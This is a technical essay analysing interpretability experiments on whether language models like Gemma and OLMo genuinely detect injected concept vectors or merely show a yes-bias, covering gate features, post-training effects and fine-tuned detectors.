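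The "Yes" features were unimportant, which counts against the simplest form of affirmative bias, in which the vector activates features that raise the "Yes" logit. This result does not rule out a bias that lowers the "No" logit, which would also increase the Yes–No logit difference but would not rely on the "Yes" features.

Gemma's claims of detection also often begin with a word other than "Yes". The three successful replies that Macar and colleagues quote open with "Oh", "Okay" and "I detect". A feature that makes "Yes" more likely as the first word may have little effect on such replies, even if the injection biases the model toward claiming detection. Consistent with this, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman report in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling* that, in a pilot, asking an untrained model for a one-word yes or no considerably reduced its detection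 rate.

### Why gate activity falls for either sign of the vector

The top gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activation falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers inject a concept vector or its reverse, so a plot of activation against strength looks like an upside-down V.

A transcoder feature can't produce this shape by reading the injected vector directly. Its activation is approximately

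max(0, *r* · *h* + *c*)

where *h* is the residual stream, *r* is the feature's set of reading weights and *c* is a constant. Injection changes the sum inside the brackets by *α* (*r* · *v*). If a positive *α* lowers the sum, a negative *α* raises it.

Some earlier step must therefore respond to both signs. Macar and colleagues attribute it to evidence carriers, which are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. A carrier becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in the direction to which it responds, and its output lowers the gates. A vector and its reverse can excite different carriers that suppress the same gate. Two carriers are enough to show how this works:

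carrier 1 = max(0, *α*)

carrier 2 = max(0, −*α*)

gate = max(0, 10 − 2 × carrier 1 − 2 × carrier 2)

The gate is 10 without injection and 4 at both *α* = 3 and *α* = −3. This could explain why, for some pairs of concepts, injecting either A − B or B − A led Gemma to claim detection.

The real model has hundreds of thousands of carriers. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that activates when the "granite" vector is injected. Others respond to interjections and informal transitions in text, and a few to words that come just before "yes". Ablating 441,000 carriers reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, while patching them all into runs without injection raised detection in those runs to only about 10.5%. The drop is weak evidence about the mechanism, because resetting so many features that rise with injection nearly undoes the injection.

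The effect on the top gate is better evidence. For six concepts at strength 4, ablating all the carriers identified for that gate roughly doubled its activation, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. The researchers had selected these carriers for their effect on the gate, so they could expect an increase, but its size suggests that the carriers account for much of the suppression.

The rescaling of the residual stream before each layer could also produce the upside-down V, because a large injection of either sign would shrink the part of the stream that activates the gate. The carrier experiment suggests that rescaling is not the whole explanation, but doesn't measure how much it contributes. Recording the gates' activations while injecting random vectors of the same length would help measure this, since rescaling depends mainly on a vector's length, not its meaning.

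The top gate's activation also correlates much more strongly with injection strength (−0.851) than with detection (−0.228, or about 5% of the variance). Carriers suppress this gate even for "monuments", a concept that Gemma never reported. This gate alone therefore explains little of why Gemma reports some concepts and misses others. Macar and colleagues suggest that detection fails when the gates stay too active, which may still be true of the 200 gates together.

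### Whether the gates would fall on other questions

This circuit is compatible with a general yes-bias. The gates are active before "no" in ordinary text on many subjects, so they may contribute to many kinds of denial. If the "bread" vector suppresses them when the model reads "Do you detect an injected thought?", it might also do so when the model reads "Is the Earth flat?" Macar and colleagues do not report testing the gates on unrelated questions, so their experiments show how an injection leads to a yes, but not whether that route depends on the question.

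General-purpose gates would not count against detection by themselves. A model that detects injections still has to express the result as a word, and it may well use the same features to deny an injection as to deny that the Earth is flat. What matters is whether injection suppresses those features regardless of the question. Researchers could record the gates on both questions, with and without the same vector:

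| Gates on "Is the Earth flat?" | What the result would favour |
|---|---|
| Active without injection, and fall as far as on the introspection question | A general yes-bias or a shift toward uncertainty |
| Active without injection, and stay active with it | Detection or a prompt-specific yes-bias |
| Inactive in both cases | No general yes-bias through these gates, though one could use other features |

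The paper's own method of steering attribution would suit this comparison. For each feature *f* with activation *a*(*f*), it multiplies the effect of injection strength on the activation by the effect of the activation on the model's output *L*. For features in a single layer, the products add up to the total effect, apart from what the features fail to capture:

∂*L*/∂*α* ≈ Σ (∂*L*/∂*a*(*f*)) × (∂*a*(*f*)/∂*α*)

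The researchers add up these products as injection strength rises from zero to full, so that the total covers the whole effect of a strong injection. For "bread", this method again identifies the top gate as an important feature. Applying it to the Yes–No logit difference on "Is the Earth flat?" would show whether the injection affects that answer through the same gates.

Behavioural results from other studies give only indirect evidence. In *Introspection or entropy?*, injection made a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model less likely to answer yes to factual questions such as "Is the Earth round?" Weaker "No" features alone would not do that, so injection must affect that model's answers in other ways too. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports a rise in "yes" in the middle layers of Qwen and Llama for the introspection question, but mostly not for unrelated questions. Late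 layers then suppress this rise, and may contain something like Gemma's gates.

### The effect of post-training

The base version of Gemma3-27B claims detection about as often without injection as with it. This is evidence that the vectors don't push every version of the model toward yes. The base model's rate without injection was 42.3%, and a push of one logit would have raised it to about 67%. The comparison is imperfect because Macar and colleagues computed separate vectors for each version. The base model also showed no special role for layer 45, and its top gate had a much weaker upside-down V. But the researchers examined the gate with a transcoder trained on the assistant version, which may describe the base model less well.

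To find out which stage of training enables a model to detect injections, researchers tested successive checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released one from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The model did not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one until after DPO, when its false positive rate fell to about zero.

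The researchers then took the checkpoint from before DPO and trained copies of it on the same 5,000 pairs in different ways:

| Further training | True positive rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Supervised, on the preferred replies | −13.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

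A different training method that also contrasts the two replies gave +14.3 points, so the contrast seems to matter more than the particular formula. The subject of the replies mattered less. DPO on mathematics alone gave +7.8 points, and removing any one subject left a gain of at least 8.3. The same approach gave at most 4.6 points on the Gemma base model, compared with 38.2 for Google's assistant version.

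These results show that discrimination depends on post-training, but they don't show that post-training creates a detector. It may instead create a firm default "No" that injection disrupts. A shift toward uncertainty would produce much of the same pattern, because the base model is already near indifference and has less room to move than a model with a firm "No". This shift alone cannot explain why Gemma reports some concepts on more than half of trials, but damage to the default "No" could also leave the model with a preference for yes.

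Macar and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, disrupting that denial might make a model say yes more often to questions about its inner life but not to questions about geography, which would be a prompt-specific yes-bias. When the researchers disabled refusals in Gemma, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%. The OLMo result for mathematics complicates this explanation, since replies about mathematics presumably contain few denials of having thoughts.

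### A trained bias vector

Macar and colleagues also raised detection by keeping Gemma's weights fixed and training a single extra vector, which was added whether or not there was an injection. The training examples covered 400 concepts. Half had an injection and a reply that reported it, and the other half had no injection and a denial. On 100 concepts not used in training, the best vector, at layer 29, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points, with no false positives.

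The bias vector is the same on every trial, so it contains no information about whether an injection occurred. Any difference between trials with and without an injection must therefore come from the injection. The researchers conclude that the model has an ability that ordinary prompting does not bring out.

But an injection that merely biases the model toward yes would give the same result. Suppose the Yes–No logit difference is −9 without injection and −2 with it, and the bias vector adds 4 to both, making them −5 and +2. The detection rate rises from 12% to 88%, while the false positive rate rises from about 0.01% to 0.7%, so 100 control trials would probably show no false positives. The injection's seven-logit effect could reflect either detection or bias, and the added vector makes it visible in both cases.

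The bias vector seems to bias the model towards agreement. Under the logit lens, it showed a general "YES" component that became prominent in layers 33 to 36. With the vector in place, the top gate was less active and features in the last few layers mattered more.

The bias vector also made Gemma worse at a different test of self-knowledge, in which the researchers asked whether it had written a reply that was sometimes its own and sometimes text they had inserted. With the vector, Gemma recognized inserted text 16.1% of the time, down from 36.3%, and correctly claimed its own replies slightly more often. It claimed authorship more often in both cases. The researchers likewise conclude that the vector mainly produces a more assertive style of reporting.

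### Fine-tuned detectors and a shared late direction

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report injections. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of 121 concepts outside its training set, up from 7.9% before training, and made no false claims in trials without an injection. The training also taught the models to answer no when the injected vector was random but the same length as the concept vectors. Gemma 2 9B did so on 94% of these trials, so the length of the vector does not explain that model's yes answers.

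The direction of a concept vector carries the detection signal. The researchers computed concept vectors in several other ways and rescaled them to the same length. The detection rate was at least 64% for methods whose vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with the training vectors, but at most 9% for methods below 0.3. The fine-tuned model had learned to recognize a certain family of vectors, not foreign activity in general.

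Fonseca Rivera and Africa measured how injecting a concept vector changes the residual stream at each layer of Gemma 2 9B. They averaged the changes at the last layer, 41, to get a shared detection direction. For 18 concepts outside the training set, the cosine between the change and this direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, where the vector was injected, to about 0.75 at layer 41. The changes for different concepts start out in different directions and gradually turn toward a common one.

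Any mechanism that gives the same answer whether the injected concept is bread or volcanoes must favour the same words at the output, so its late effects will tend to point the same way, whether it is a detector or a yes-bias. This shared direction at the end of the computation is not the same as a linear confound, which concerns the injected vector itself, at the start. In the example with two carriers, *α* = 3 and *α* = −3 have the same late effect although the injections are opposite, which no linear rule on the injected vector allows.

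The distinction disappears if the layers in between act linearly. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that a matrix *A* and a constant vector *b* predict the change at the last layer quite well:

predicted change = *A* *v* + *b*

For concepts left out of the fit, the prediction had a cosine of 0.85 with the actual change. Let *q* be the output row for "Yes" minus the row for "No". If the prediction were exact, then apart from the final rescaling, the Yes–No logit difference would change by

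*q* · (*A* *v* + *b*) = (*A*ᵀ *q*) · *v* + *q* · *b*

The first term is a linear confound, with *w* = *A*ᵀ*q*. The second is the same for every concept vector but must be zero when there is no injection, so the formula cannot hold for very weak injections. Injecting −*v* would show which term matters more, because it reverses the sign of the first term but not the second. A good linear fit to these late changes therefore makes a linear confound harder to rule out, although 0.85 is also consistent with some nonlinear effects.

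A bias already present in the raw vectors is a less likely explanation. Injecting the predicted change directly at layer 41 gave a detection measure of 0.503, almost the same as an ordinary injection (0.502). Injecting the original concept vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, below the 0.348 measured with no injection. These figures cannot be the share of replies that claim detection, because the model made no false claims without injection. They still show that the vector has to pass through the intermediate layers to have its effect.

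For the concept "anger", the researchers also multiplied the vectors by the output matrix. The original vector gave −1.7 for "Yes" and 0.0 for "No", while the predicted change gave +95.8 and −155.9. The intermediate layers had turned a nearly neutral vector into a strong preference for "Yes". If they do this for every question, the model has a general yes-bias. The training did nothing to discourage such a bias, because every example with an injection asked about injections, and the ordinary instructions mixed into the training contained no injections.

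Thompson and colleagues trained Gemma3-27B to detect injections using more varied answers. Some prompts asked for yes or no, but one told the model to answer "east" if it detected a concept and "west" if it did not. The trained model detected concepts outside its training set with 100% accuracy. A fixed preference for "Yes" would not help with the east/west prompt, so the effect of the injection has to depend on the instructions. But the test prompts had appeared in training, so the model may have learned which word to give for each one.

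Thompson and colleagues injected each vector at its original size and only while the model read the prompt. They doubt that the gate mechanism carries over to these conditions, because Macar and colleagues used stronger injections, kept the vector active during the reply and asked the model to detect and identify the injection together. Recording gate activity in the ordinary Gemma model on east/west prompts would show whether features that promote "No" still matter when "no" is not one of the answers.
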